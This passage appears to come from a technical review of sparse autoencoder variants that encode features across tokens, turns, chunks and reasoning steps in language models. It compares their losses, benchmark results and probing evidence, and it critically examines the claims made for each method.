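$$z_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{L} B_\tau\, z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \epsilon_t$$

The matrices $B_\tau$ describe delayed influences, and $M$ describes influences between features at the same token. The remainder, $\epsilon_t$, is what those influences don't predict. If the entry of $B_8$ from "appeals" to "affirmed" were 0.5, an "appeals" strength of 4 would add 2 to the predicted strength of "affirmed" eight tokens later.

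Training minimises the reconstruction error plus L1 penalties on $\epsilon_t$ and on the matrices. As in the T-SAE, each code is computed from the current activation alone, and the relations affect it only through training. Song and colleagues trained their main model on 50 million unshuffled tokens from Pythia-160M, with 3,072 features and delays of up to 20 tokens. The delayed matrices alone have about 189 million entries.

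On artificial data generated by the kind of equation the method assumes, it recovered the hidden variables with an average correlation of about 0.9, even with 1,024 dimensions. An earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. The high correlation shows that the training procedure works when the assumed equation holds, but it is uncertain whether the equation holds for a language model.

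Song and colleagues also aimed to guarantee identifiability, meaning that any two models that fit the data equally well must contain the same concepts, apart from their order and scale. Their preprint relied on a theorem for nonlinear systems, but they show in the final NeurIPS version that this argument fails for their linear equation whenever concepts influence each other at the same token. Their new theorem requires each activation to have at least as many numbers as there are concepts. The main model has 3,072 features and each activation has 768 numbers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

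To test the method on real text, Song and colleagues chose patterns they expected to find, such as "APPEALS" coming before "AFFIRMED" in legal documents. They divided the coefficient for the expected pair by the standard deviation of all coefficients. The score was 19.95 for legal text, compared with 0.54 for a regression on an ordinary SAE's codes. For XML files the scores were 8.63 and 0.94, and for emails 2.66 and 0.74. The comparison probably favours the new method, because its L1 penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero, which shrinks the standard deviation. Song and colleagues don't mention such a penalty for the regression.

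They also found a relation from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81. For each pair, they kept only the largest coefficient across all 20 delays, so it doesn't show how long the influence takes. They call the relations causal, but they did not change one concept inside the language model to see whether another changed too. "Appeals" and "affirmed" may appear together just because both belong to the standard form of a court ruling.

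The labels are also unstable. In one table of examples, feature 1856 stands for technical error messages in one row and for the volume number of a legal citation in another. If a feature has several unrelated meanings, a coefficient between two features doesn't establish a relation between two concepts.

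## What changes when one sparse code describes several tokens?

The Persistent SAE, T-SAE and TFA all produce a separate code for every token. With 128 active features per token, a 500-token answer has 64,000 feature strengths to read. Some methods instead encode a longer piece of text at once, so the same answer gets a single code with 128 active features. A passage-level feature such as "This text is in English" then takes up one place in the code for the whole answer instead of one at every token, which weakens the old objection about such features.

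### What an average keeps

The simplest way to turn a span of text into a single input is to average its activations. If a topic has a component of 4 along its direction at every token in a 32-token span, the average also has a component of 4. If a feature has a component of 4 at one token and 0 elsewhere, its component in the average is only 4/32, or 0.125. A feature with a component of 4 at half the tokens and 0 at the rest averages to 2, the same as a feature with a component of 2 at every token.

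Averaging activations before encoding them also changes which features the code includes. Suppose a topic feature has strength 1 at all 32 tokens, and each token also has 20 features of strength 4 that appear at no other token. A TopK SAE that keeps 20 features per token keeps only the stronger ones, so the topic is missing from all 32 codes and therefore from their average. If the feature directions don't overlap, averaging the activations first leaves the topic at strength 1 and reduces each of the 640 other features to 0.125. Averaging therefore helps most with weak but persistent features, which the T-SAE's contrastive loss does little to preserve.

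Averaging almost erases a passing mention of Paris. It also discards the order of the activations, because the same activations give the same average in any order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" can still have different averages, but only because the language model has already encoded some of the difference in the individual activations.

### Averaging a turn of conversation

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. With $\bar{x}$ for the average, the loss is the ordinary one:

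$$\|\bar{x} - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{x}))\|^2$$

An average of several tokens' activations has as many numbers as a single activation, so existing SAE code works unchanged. One experiment trained an SAE with 32,768 features and a BatchTopK budget of 128 on averaged activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large set of real chatbot conversations. One pass over about 1.58 million averages took roughly 1.5 hours on four H100 processors. The same data would have given a per-token SAE 266 million inputs. The language model must still process every token, so the reduction in computation applies only to training the SAE.

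Der and colleagues then compared how well different feature lists describe 2,000 turns that were not used to train the SAEs. They got one list per turn from a per-token SAE by either summing each feature's strengths over the turn or taking the maximum. In a matching test, they gave a judge model the descriptions of the listed features and had it pick the correct turn out of ten. In a coverage test, they gave it a 24-part summary of the turn, with entries such as tone and intended audience, and had it choose the more complete of two lists. They also used text embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, to measure how similar the descriptions were to the summary.

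| Features | Right turn picked from ten | Coverage comparisons won | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 0.663 |
| Per-token, summed | 87.0% | 60.2% | 0.647 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.617 |

As expected, averaging removes the rare details that identify a turn, leaving features that describe the turn as a whole.

The size of the coverage advantage is uncertain. When Der and colleagues supplied the opening of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, the judge preferred the turn-averaged lists in only 49.1% of comparisons. A smaller judge preferred them in 62.7% or 82.7%, depending on whether the opening was supplied. The summaries also avoided quoting or paraphrasing the text, which favours general descriptions. Some of the difference may also come from the labelling, because the labelling model received whole turns for the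 turn-averaged SAE but highlighted tokens for the per-token SAE.

In one example from Der and colleagues, a chatbot gives 95 instead of 88 as the largest number under 100 with no 9 in it. The turn-averaged SAE had a feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token list had nothing about errors. But the feature may just detect such puzzles, which chatbots of that period often got wrong. Testing it on correct answers would settle the question. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand. They also hand-picked two documents of 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, in which the SAE still found recognisable subjects despite having trained on spans about 150 times shorter.

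Der and colleagues also used the features to build attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the model's output. With four layers and 128 features per code, a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 5,000 candidate nodes if each code covers a turn, and 128,000 if each covers a token. But pooling a per-token SAE's features by turn makes the graph about as small, and they built their comparison graphs this way. The pooled per-token features explained more of the model's computation than the turn-averaged ones on both of their measures. The estimated effects were also less accurate for turn-averaged features when the team checked them by adding feature directions to the activations in 300 conversations.

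### Combining averages and single tokens

A turn-averaged SAE can't stand in for a per-token SAE. Der and colleagues measured the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), on which a reconstruction of all zeros would score 1:

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

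On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE does worse than returning nothing at all.

The nested SAE is an attempt to get both kinds of feature from one dictionary. It trains the whole dictionary to reconstruct single activations and the first half, 16,384 features, to reconstruct the turn average:

$$\sum_t \|x_t - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x_t))\|^2 + \alpha\, \|\bar{x} - \mathrm{dec}_h(\mathrm{enc}_h(\bar{x}))\|^2$$

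The subscript $h$ restricts the encoder and decoder to that half. The design resembles the T-SAE, but it averages over the turn instead of comparing adjacent tokens. It reconstructs single tokens almost as well as a per-token SAE and did best on both measures of how much the attribution graphs explain. But its summed feature lists won only 31.5% of the coverage comparisons, so the two kinds of training signal haven't yet produced one dictionary that does well on all of these measures.

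The decoupled version trains one SAE on $\bar{x}$ and another on the remainder $x_t - \bar{x}$, with 64 active features each. Like TFA, it separates a slow part from a fast part, but its average includes later tokens as well as earlier ones. Attribution between the two sets of features also fails, because adding the same vector to every token of the turn shifts $x_t$ and $\bar{x}$ by the same amount and leaves the remainder unchanged.

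### Reconstructing a passage or predicting its neighbour

The average activation over a span still reflects formatting and favourite words that recur throughout it. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether the SAE should reconstruct the average it receives or predict the average of another passage. They took pairs of neighbouring chunks, *A* and *B*, from the same document, each 32 to 512 tokens long. The language model processed each chunk separately, so attention could not copy anything from *A* into the activations for *B*.

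Write $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the two average activations and $\hat{y}(\mu_A)$ for the SAE's output when it reads $\mu_A$. Leaving out a scaling constant and the usual term for reviving inactive features, the Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk losses are

$$L_{mean} = \|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2$$

$$L_{cross} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\right)$$

Suppose chunks *A* and *B* both have a component of 4 along a volcano direction. *A* also has a component of 3 along a direction for bulleted lists, and *B* has a component of 3 along one for dialogue. Mean-Chunk needs both the volcano feature and the list feature to reconstruct $\mu_A$. In Cross-Chunk, the volcano feature alone predicts $\mu_B$ with a squared error of 9, because the dialogue component is missing. Adding the list feature at strength 3 raises the error to 18, so training discourages it.

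If lists usually continue into the next chunk, though, the list feature will help predict that chunk, and training will keep it. Cross-Chunk therefore tends to learn features for whatever neighbouring passages share, including language and layout as well as subject. These features also have a slightly unusual meaning, because a feature's direction describes what its presence in one chunk predicts about the other. For example, a feature active on lists of ingredients could have a direction that represents cooking instructions.

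Joint-Chunk makes both predictions from one code:

$$L_{joint} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[\frac{\|\hat{y}_{self}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2}{b_{self}} + \alpha\,\frac{\|\hat{y}_{partner}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2}{b_{partner}}\right]$$

The constants $b_{self}$ and $b_{partner}$ are the errors that would result from always predicting the average target. The reconstruction of *A* can use all 65,536 features, while the prediction of *B* can use only the first half of them. With α = 0.25, the reconstruction counts for 80% of the loss and the prediction for 20%.

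Comparing Mean-Chunk with Cross-Chunk isolates the effect of the target, because both take the same averages as input and have the same dictionary size and feature budget. The comparison between Mean-Chunk and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave every method the same billion tokens, which provided a billion inputs for the per-token SAE but only about five million for Mean-Chunk. The budget of 128 features also covers one token in the per-token SAE and, on average, about 200 tokens in Mean-Chunk. Any gain from Mean-Chunk could come from averaging, the much tighter budget per token, or both. Testing a per-token SAE with a smaller budget would help separate these two effects.

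Wang and colleagues report more high-level features with Mean-Chunk and better retrieval of related passages with Cross-Chunk. However, the language model processes each chunk separately, as if it were the start of a document, so the SAEs never learn from activations that reflect more than 512 tokens of context.

### Keeping the order within a window

A crosscoder can encode several tokens without averaging them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues designed it to find features shared by several layers of a model (*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, 2024). One code reconstructs the activations at all those layers, but each layer has its own encoder and decoder weights. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) notes that the same approach can combine activations from different models or context positions.

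*Crosscoding Through Time: Sparse Feature Discovery Across Sequence Positions* introduces temporal crosscoders, which use the positions. (Bayazit and colleagues' study of pretraining has the same main title but is a different work.) If positions replace layers in Lindsey and colleagues' equations, a window of *K* tokens gives

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} W_{enc}^{k}\, x_k + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_k = W_{dec}^{k} f + b_{dec}^{k}$$

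Suppose an activation of (1, 0) means that a plan has failed and (0, 1) means that the writer tries something else. The two activations average to (0.5, 0.5) in either order, so the average doesn't show which came first. A crosscoder feature can distinguish the two orders if its encoder weights are (1, 0) at the first position and (0, 1) at the second, with a bias of −1. When the failure comes first, the feature's strength is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In the reverse order, the sum is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which ReLU sets to zero. If the decoder has the same weights, this one feature reconstructs both activations at the correct positions.

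Such patterns may explain why temporal crosscoders detected backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning, more often than ordinary SAEs did. On TempBench, the benchmark introduced with them, the crosscoders did best on two of the four real-world tasks.

Whether a shared code reduces how much a lasting feature counts against sparsity depends on how the crosscoder limits its features. Lindsey and colleagues penalize each feature by its strength times the sum of the lengths of its decoder vectors. A feature with strength 3 and decoder vectors of length 1 at four positions incurs a penalty of 12, the same as four separate firings of strength 3 in an ordinary SAE. They chose this rule partly to make the loss comparable with that of per-layer SAEs. Treating the decoder vectors as one long vector would reduce the penalty to 6, because the long vector has length 2. Under TopK, the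 feature would take up only one of the k places, however many positions it covered.

Separate weights for every position greatly increase the parameter count. For Gemma-2-2B and 16,384 features, the encoder and decoder of an ordinary SAE have about 75 million weights, and a crosscoder with a five-token window would have about 377 million. Some of that capacity may go to duplicate features. A comma can fall at any of the five positions, and a feature that reconstructs it at the second position has the wrong weights for the fourth, so the dictionary may need several comma features. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on the layers of an 18-layer model, crosscoders made better use of a given number of features than separate SAEs but needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss at large budgets. Neighbouring tokens differ more than neighbouring layers in some ways, so that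 ratio may not hold for crosscoders over tokens.

A crosscoder's window also has a fixed length, so a five-token crosscoder has no weights for a sixth token. A turn-averaged SAE accepts spans of any length. In their basic forms, both methods produce the code only after the model has processed the whole span, which limits their use for monitoring text as the model writes it.

### Encoding what a reasoning step adds

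In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split worked solutions to problems into steps at punctuation or line breaks. They trained a sparse autoencoder to produce one sparse code for each step, given the question and the steps before it.

The encoder is a transformer that reads the context $C_k$ and then the current step $s_k$. A matrix and a ReLU turn its final hidden state into a sparse code $\hat{h}_k$. The decoder, another transformer, receives the context and the code and has to write out the step word by word. For a step of *L* tokens, $w_1$ to $w_L$, the loss is

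$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(w_i \mid C_k, \hat{h}_k, w_{<i}) + \lambda \|\hat{h}_k\|_1$$

If the question mentions 12 boxes with 3 apples each and the step is "12 × 3 = 36", the decoder already has access to both numbers, so the code only needs to convey that the step multiplies them. TFA's novel code has a similar purpose, but here the context reaches the decoder directly, without passing through a dictionary.

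Training adjusts λ to keep the sum of the code's strengths near 10, because a code with unlimited room could store the entire step without using the context. This limits total strength but not the number of active features. Yang and colleagues also added a little random noise to the code to stop the network from storing information in tiny strengths.

They built one version from Qwen2.5-0.5B and another from Llama-3.2-1B, and trained classifiers to predict properties of a step from its code. GSM8K and MATH-500 are sets of math problems. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that remain, so lower is better.

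| Input to the classifier | Step correct? GSM8K | Step correct? MATH-500 | Error in step length, GSM8K | Perplexity of first token, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive baseline) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 28.0 | 61.0 |
| Token SAE codes, combined | 74.4% | 86.9% | 25.8 | 61.6 |
| Step-level code, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Step-level code, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The biggest gains are in predicting a step's length and first token, but the objective almost guarantees those, because a code that lets a decoder write out a step has to indicate how the step begins and roughly where it stops. Correctness is a better test. The step-level codes predict it 4 to 6 points better on GSM8K and slightly worse on MATH-500.

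The experiment can't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that language models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it, because the encoder reads the finished step. A classifier could succeed by detecting an error already in the text. It is also unclear how much the features reveal about the original language model, since the encoder and decoder start from that model's weights but then train on a new task. An ordinary SAE at least has to reproduce activations that the original model computed.

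### Why the reconstruction scores are not comparable

All of these methods have a reconstruction error, but they reconstruct different things:

| Method | What it has to reproduce | What the code can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged, Mean-Chunk | the average of the span it reads | order, brief features |
| Cross-Chunk | the average of a neighbouring span | order, and anything the neighbour doesn't share |
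| Temporal crosscoder | every activation in a short window | patterns longer than the window |
| Step-level SAE | the words of a step | a direct link to the model's own activations |

Averages are easier to reconstruct than single activations. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 between passages and 3 between the tokens of a passage, and the token-level variation is independent from token to token. An SAE that captures only the passage-level part explains 1/4 of the variance of single activations, an FVE of 0.25. In averages of 32 tokens, the token-level variance falls to 3/32, or about 0.09, so the same information explains 1/1.09 of the variance, an FVE of 0.91. The errors of Der and colleagues' turn-averaged SAE on averages (0.097) and their per-token SAE on tokens (0.162) are therefore not directly comparable.

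Temporal crosscoders do reconstruct individual activations, but their sparsity budget can be counted in two ways. Twenty active features for a five-token window could count as four per token, because the tokens share them, or as twenty per token, because each token's reconstruction can draw on all of them.

Predicting a neighbour has the opposite problem from averaging, since some of the target is impossible to know. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the SAE's FVE by that of a reference given the same inputs and targets:

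$$\mathrm{RFVE} = \frac{\mathrm{FVE}_{SAE}}{\mathrm{FVE}_{ref}}$$

For Mean-Chunk, the reference copies its input and has an FVE of 1, so the reference-normalised FVE (RFVE) of 0.938 is the same as the ordinary FVE. For predicting a neighbouring chunk, the reference is a neural network without a sparsity limit. It reached an FVE of 0.677, so one chunk's average predicts about two thirds of the variance in its neighbour's average.

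RFVE measures how much an SAE loses by being sparse, provided the reference is good. A weak reference would make any SAE look better. The score also can't rank methods with different targets, as the Joint-Chunk results show. For that method, Wang and colleagues combine the two FVEs, weighting the prediction FVE by α, and divide by the same combination for the references.

| α | FVE, own average | FVE, neighbour's average | Combined RFVE |
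|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.926 | 0.670 | 0.9355 |
| 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.670 | 0.9350 |
| 1.0 | 0.905 | 0.666 | 0.9367 |
| 1.5 | 0.897 | 0.662 | 0.9378 |

Both FVEs fall from the top row to the bottom row, but the combined score rises because a larger α gives more weight to the easier comparison, which is predicting the neighbour. The SAE comes within about 2% of its reference there, compared with a gap of 7–10% on its own average.

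## Do the steadier features capture topic and meaning?

Saying that an SAE captures a text's topic can mean that information about the topic is present somewhere in the code, that a few features hold most of that information, or that individual features stand for topics. One can be true without the others. Suppose a physics article slightly raises the strengths of 2,000 features, none of which is about physics. A probe that reads all 2,000 could identify the subject, but a person inspecting any one of them could not. A single feature could also predict physics articles very well just because it fires on Greek letters.

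The T-SAE computes each code from the current activation alone, so any topic information in the code was already in the activation. The contrastive loss can only make the encoder keep more of that information or put it into fewer features.

### How steady the features are

The smoothness score is a feature's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to how far the model's activation moved at that step, averaged over texts and the features that fire in them. Lower scores mean steadier features. The table gives the scores Bhalla and colleagues reported and those Luo and colleagues got from their retrained SAEs.

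| Features | Pythia-160M, original | Pythia-160M, retrained | Gemma-2-2B, original | Gemma-2-2B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE, high-level | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| T-SAE, low-level | – | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka, all | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| BatchTopK, all | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The two sets of results agree well on Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-160M, the retrained T-SAE has the opposite pattern. Its high-level features are less steady than both its low-level features and the features of ordinary SAEs.

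The score depends on how strong the features are, which may explain some of this. When the activation moves by the same amount, a feature that drops from 10 to 8 gets a worse score than one that switches between 1 and 0. Bhalla and colleagues also tried three measures that cancel out a feature's strength by comparing its fast and slow variation. The T-SAE's high-level features were steadier than the Matryoshka SAE's first group on all three, by a wide margin on two (3.85 against 7.94, and 3.17 against 5.87) and barely on the third (0.75 against 0.77). The extra steadiness therefore seems real, at least on Gemma-2-2B.

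### What probes recover from the T-SAE

Bhalla and colleagues tested what the steadier features contain by training probes on MMLU exam questions, with the same three labels as in their ablations. The label for meaning was the question's subject, such as "Professional Medicine", the label for context was which question the token came from, and the label for grammar was the token's part of speech. The probes used 1, 5, 10 or 20 features, or the whole code. The researchers chose the features by comparing each one's average strength on tokens with and without the label.

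The T-SAE was clearly better than the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs at identifying the subject and the question, and about as good at identifying part of speech. The same pattern held in both language models, and on both Wikipedia and FineFineWeb, a collection of web pages sorted by field. Bhalla and colleagues published these accuracies as curves, so the ablation on Pythia-160M gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Removing the contrastive loss lowered accuracy by 0.07 on subject and 0.10 on question.

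They also trained probes on the raw activations. When a probe gets only a few inputs, the comparison is unfair to the raw activations, because single entries of an activation vector rarely mean anything by themselves. A probe on the whole activation is a better reference, although it has only 768 or 2,304 inputs, compared with about 16,000 for a probe on a whole SAE code.

The probes that use few features support the claim that subject information is concentrated, and the single-feature probe comes closest to testing individual features. But a feature can predict a question's subject without representing that subject. For example, algebra questions contain many symbols, so a feature for mathematical notation would identify many of these questions even if it didn't represent algebra.

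### Are subject and question fair stand-ins for meaning?

Question identity is a poor proxy for meaning. Two tokens from the same question share names, phrasing and layout as well as a subject, and any of these could make their codes similar. The contrastive loss also trains the encoder to produce codes that identify their source text, which is very close to what a question-identity probe tests, so a good score mostly confirms that the training worked.

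Subject is a better label because questions with different wording can share the same subject. This advantage holds only if the test questions are kept entirely out of the probe's training data. If tokens from one question appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can predict the subject by memorising the question.

Topic is only a small part of meaning. "The drug cured the patient" and "the drug killed the patient" have the same topic, so a code that gave both sentences identical high-level features could still score perfectly on a topic probe. Probes of this kind can show that features track topic, but they give no evidence that the features capture who did what to whom or whether a statement is true.

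### Do the two groups specialise?

Bhalla and colleagues repeated the probes on each part of the dictionary separately. The T-SAE's high-level group was better than its low-level group at identifying subjects and questions, but the two groups identified part of speech about equally well. In the Matryoshka SAE, the first group accounted for nearly all of the accuracy on every label.

The contrastive loss concentrates topic information in a fifth of the dictionary, roughly 3,200 features, but it does not separate meaning from grammar. The high-level group, which has to reconstruct activations on its own, still carries grammatical information.

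The separation looked cleaner in two-dimensional plots. Bhalla and colleagues encoded the last 20 tokens of each question and plotted the codes with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together. High-level codes clustered by subject and question, while low-level codes clustered by part of speech. When Luo and colleagues made similar plots for their retrained T-SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the high-level codes separated European history from the other subjects but mixed abstract algebra, astronomy, business ethics and computer security. The choice of subjects or the retraining may explain the different result, but it makes the plots weak evidence for or against the separation.

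### Texts joined end to end

A text that changes subject abruptly shows individual features more directly. Bhalla and colleagues joined a Latin passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and an English excerpt from the Bhagavad Gita, and plotted the five most active features across the sequence. The T-SAE's features switched on and off at the joins. An automated labeller called one of them "Non-english text" and another "Worship and spiritual practices". It linked two others to formal or technical writing and the last to expressions of emotion.

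The leading Matryoshka features fluctuated from token to token and fired in all three passages. Their labels included "The word 'the'" and "Code syntax endings".

The worship feature matches the subject of the Gita. "Non-english text" correctly describes the language of the *Principia* passage, but it is unrelated to mechanics or gravity. The joined texts differ in language, period and format as well as subject, so a feature for any of these would also switch at a join. Splicing two modern English articles on different subjects would be a harder test.

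Another sequence combined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Again, the T-SAE's most active features mostly changed where one text ended and the next began, and the *Animal Farm* article activated a feature labelled "Historical literature and academic writing". Within the biology question, some features rose and fell with each answer option, so even the high-level features partly follow layout.

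Some features also kept firing in later, unrelated passages. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model retains earlier context and that the T-SAE reveals it. The T-SAE has no memory of its own, so the later activations must have caused those features to fire. However, the later passage could have produced such activations without the earlier text, for instance if the feature represents formal writing and both passages are formal. Running the later passage alone would distinguish these explanations, because if the feature still fired, the earlier text would not be responsible.

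### Finding subject features without labels

Another way to find topic features, using the Persistent SAE, is to pick those with the longest memories. Luo and colleagues tested this on exam questions from five subjects. They joined segments of equal length so that the subject changed at every join, and trained a linear probe to identify the subject at each token. They kept whole source documents out of the training data so that the probe could not succeed by recognising a question.

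The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the probe rates a token from a given subject above a token from another subject. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe first received only the features with the highest λ, then more and more of the dictionary. The table shows some results for Gemma-2-2B, where 1% of the dictionary is 164 features.

| Code | Order of features | AUC, 1% | AUC, 10% | AUC, all |
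|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent SAE state | slowest first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE state | random | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | random | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged over tokens with λ = 0.9 | random | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with a learned λ per feature | slowest first | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The slowest 1% of features provide nearly all the subject information that the probe can get from the full state. This is strong evidence that subject information is concentrated in these features, particularly because the ranking used no subject labels.

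Averaging the codes of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE over recent tokens captures more subject information than the Persistent SAE, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.83. Averaging helps because it combines evidence of the topic from many tokens. However, the averaged codes give a worse reconstruction, explaining only 25% of the variance, or 33% with a refitted decoder, against 73% for the Persistent SAE.

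The comparison at 1% also unfairly favors the Persistent SAE. BatchTopK has about 20 active features per token, so a random 1% of its dictionary contains an active feature on at most about a fifth of tokens. On the rest, the probe receives only zeros. The low AUC therefore reflects the random choice as much as the features themselves. A fairer comparison would rank the averaged BatchTopK features by how long the signal lasts along each feature's direction.

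Luo and colleagues also compared the λ ranking with one that used subject labels, and the λ ranking did nearly as well. For each subject, the labelled ranking ordered features by their average state on that subject relative to the others. It took the best feature for each subject in turn, then the next best. This rule favours features with large states, even though a faint feature that differs reliably between subjects could be more useful to a probe. The λ ranking therefore comes close to a reasonable use of labels, but that use may not be the best one.

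A further demonstration is less convincing. It joined one sentence from each of four subjects and measured how similar the states were within a sentence and between sentences. The gap was 0.57 for the slow features' states, 0.14 for the T-SAE's high-level codes, and only 0.03 for the momentary strengths that feed the slow states. But a running average makes the states of nearby tokens similar whatever it averages. With λ = 0.9 and completely random inputs, the expected correlation is 0.59 between states five tokens apart and 0.12 between states 20 tokens apart. Some of the 0.57 would therefore appear even if the features had nothing to do with the subject. The probe results don't have this weakness, because smoothing alone can't help a probe identify the subject of an unfamiliar document.

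The features that most often fire near a given feature responded more strongly to a continuing subject than that feature did. Luo and colleagues conclude that subject information is spread across groups of related features. A slow feature may be a useful part of such a group, but none of the evidence here establishes that it represents a subject by itself.

### Counting features that mean something

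Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 features drawn at random from each dictionary. For each feature, they collected ten passages from different documents on which it was strongly active. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assessed the passages without being told the name of the method or how strongly the feature was active. A feature counted as high-level if one concept or function explained at least six of the ten passages and no surface rule could explain the pattern. Surface rules included fixed phrases, punctuation, markup and named entities, so a feature for Paris would not count.

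The judge rated 34.8% of 1,000 Mean-Chunk features as high-level, compared with 17.2% of 1,000 BatchTopK features. The 95% intervals are about 32–38% and 15–20%, so random sampling of features can't explain the gap, though the intervals don't account for possible mistakes by the judge. About two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features still failed the test.

The judge may also have had a harder task with the token-level SAEs. A token-level feature can respond to a single word in a passage, and the judge could not see which word because the strengths were hidden. This would not matter much for a feature that follows the topic of a whole passage, but it could make the judge miss a narrower concept, such as an apology inside a long email.

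The T-SAE's share was 16.8%, no better than BatchTopK's, so training features to stay steady did not appear to produce more features with a clear high-level meaning. But the 1,000 sampled features came from the whole dictionary, and only a fifth of a T-SAE's features, the high-level group, are trained to be steady. About 200 of the sampled features would have come from that group, so a modest improvement there might not show in the total. Counting the group separately would show whether it improved. Wang and colleagues also used their own version of the T-SAE, whose loss can push apart codes from the same passage.

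### Following a document from one passage to the next

To measure persistence across passages, Wang and colleagues calculated how often a feature fires in both chunks of a pair. The feature's lift is this rate for adjacent chunks from the same document minus the rate for chunks of the same lengths from different documents. For example, a feature that fires in both chunks for 6% of same-document pairs and 1% of different-document pairs has a lift of 0.05. Cross-Chunk had the highest average lift.

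Subtracting the mixed pairs removes the advantage of features that fire everywhere, but the measure still favours common features over rare ones. A feature that fires on 1% of chunks and always continues into the next has a lift of 0.0099, while one that fires on half of all chunks and continues only 60% of the time has a lift of 0.05. A dictionary with many rare but dependable topic features could therefore score badly.

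Retrieval tests the whole code instead of single features. Given one chunk, the task was to compare codes and find another chunk from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The number of distinct words in both chunks, divided by the number in at least one, was at most 0.10. Two chunks with 100 distinct words each could therefore share at most 18, and many of those would be words like "the" and "of".

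Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk among the top five in 77.0% of cases, and the T-SAE, the better of the two token-level SAEs, did so in 64.1%. Random guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time. In one example about volcanic activity, the two chunks shared no content words.

The codes must contain much more specific information than the type of document. If a code revealed only that a chunk was legal text, and 5% of the candidates were legal, about 37 candidates would remain, and picking five of those at random would succeed about 13% of the time. A shared writing style or layout could supply some of the extra information. Cross-Chunk also has an advantage because its training task, predicting a neighbouring chunk, is very similar to the test. Distractors on the same subject would show whether the codes capture a document's specific content or only its subject.

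Classifying scientific preprints into eight fields is further from that training task. A linear probe on Cross-Chunk codes, trained on 1,024 papers per field, reached 82.9% accuracy on papers from 2023 or later, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This was the best result of the methods compared. Wang and colleagues also tested how well the codes group papers by field, using three measures that need no probe and for which higher is better. Neighbour purity is the share of a paper's ten nearest neighbours that belong to its field. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is how often a majority vote among the ten closest earlier papers gives the right field for a later one. The silhouette score measures how well separated the fields are.

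| SAE | Neighbour purity | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.667 | 0.745 | 0.086 |
| T-SAE | 0.678 | 0.744 | 0.102 |
| Mean-Chunk | 0.666 | 0.736 | 0.068 |
| Cross-Chunk | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.100 |

Cross-Chunk's lead in purity was modest and varied by subject. It was largest in quantitative biology, at 9.7 percentage points, while the token-level SAEs did better in economics and mathematics.

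Mean-Chunk has twice as many high-level features as BatchTopK but is no better at placing papers near others in the same field. These two measures can differ because a feature with a clear meaning may not help identify a paper's field. For example, a feature for texts that give instructions does little to distinguish economics papers from statistics papers, while a combination of features that are hard to name can separate the two fields.

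## Do predictive codes reveal events, sentence structure and dialogue?

Subject labels are a poor test of TFA because its predictive code is meant to follow how a text unfolds. Lubana and colleagues therefore looked for larger patterns: the events of a story, the grammar of a misleading sentence, the layout of a graph and the turns of a chat. For each, they compared whole predictive codes with TFA's novel codes and with the codes of ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, mostly on Gemma-2-2B.

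Good results could arise simply because the predictive code changes slowly. It is a weighted average of material from earlier tokens, so, like the Persistent SAE's states, it would change slowly even in a text of random words. A map of the similarities between all pairs of tokens would then show high values along its diagonal, much as it would for a text divided into events.

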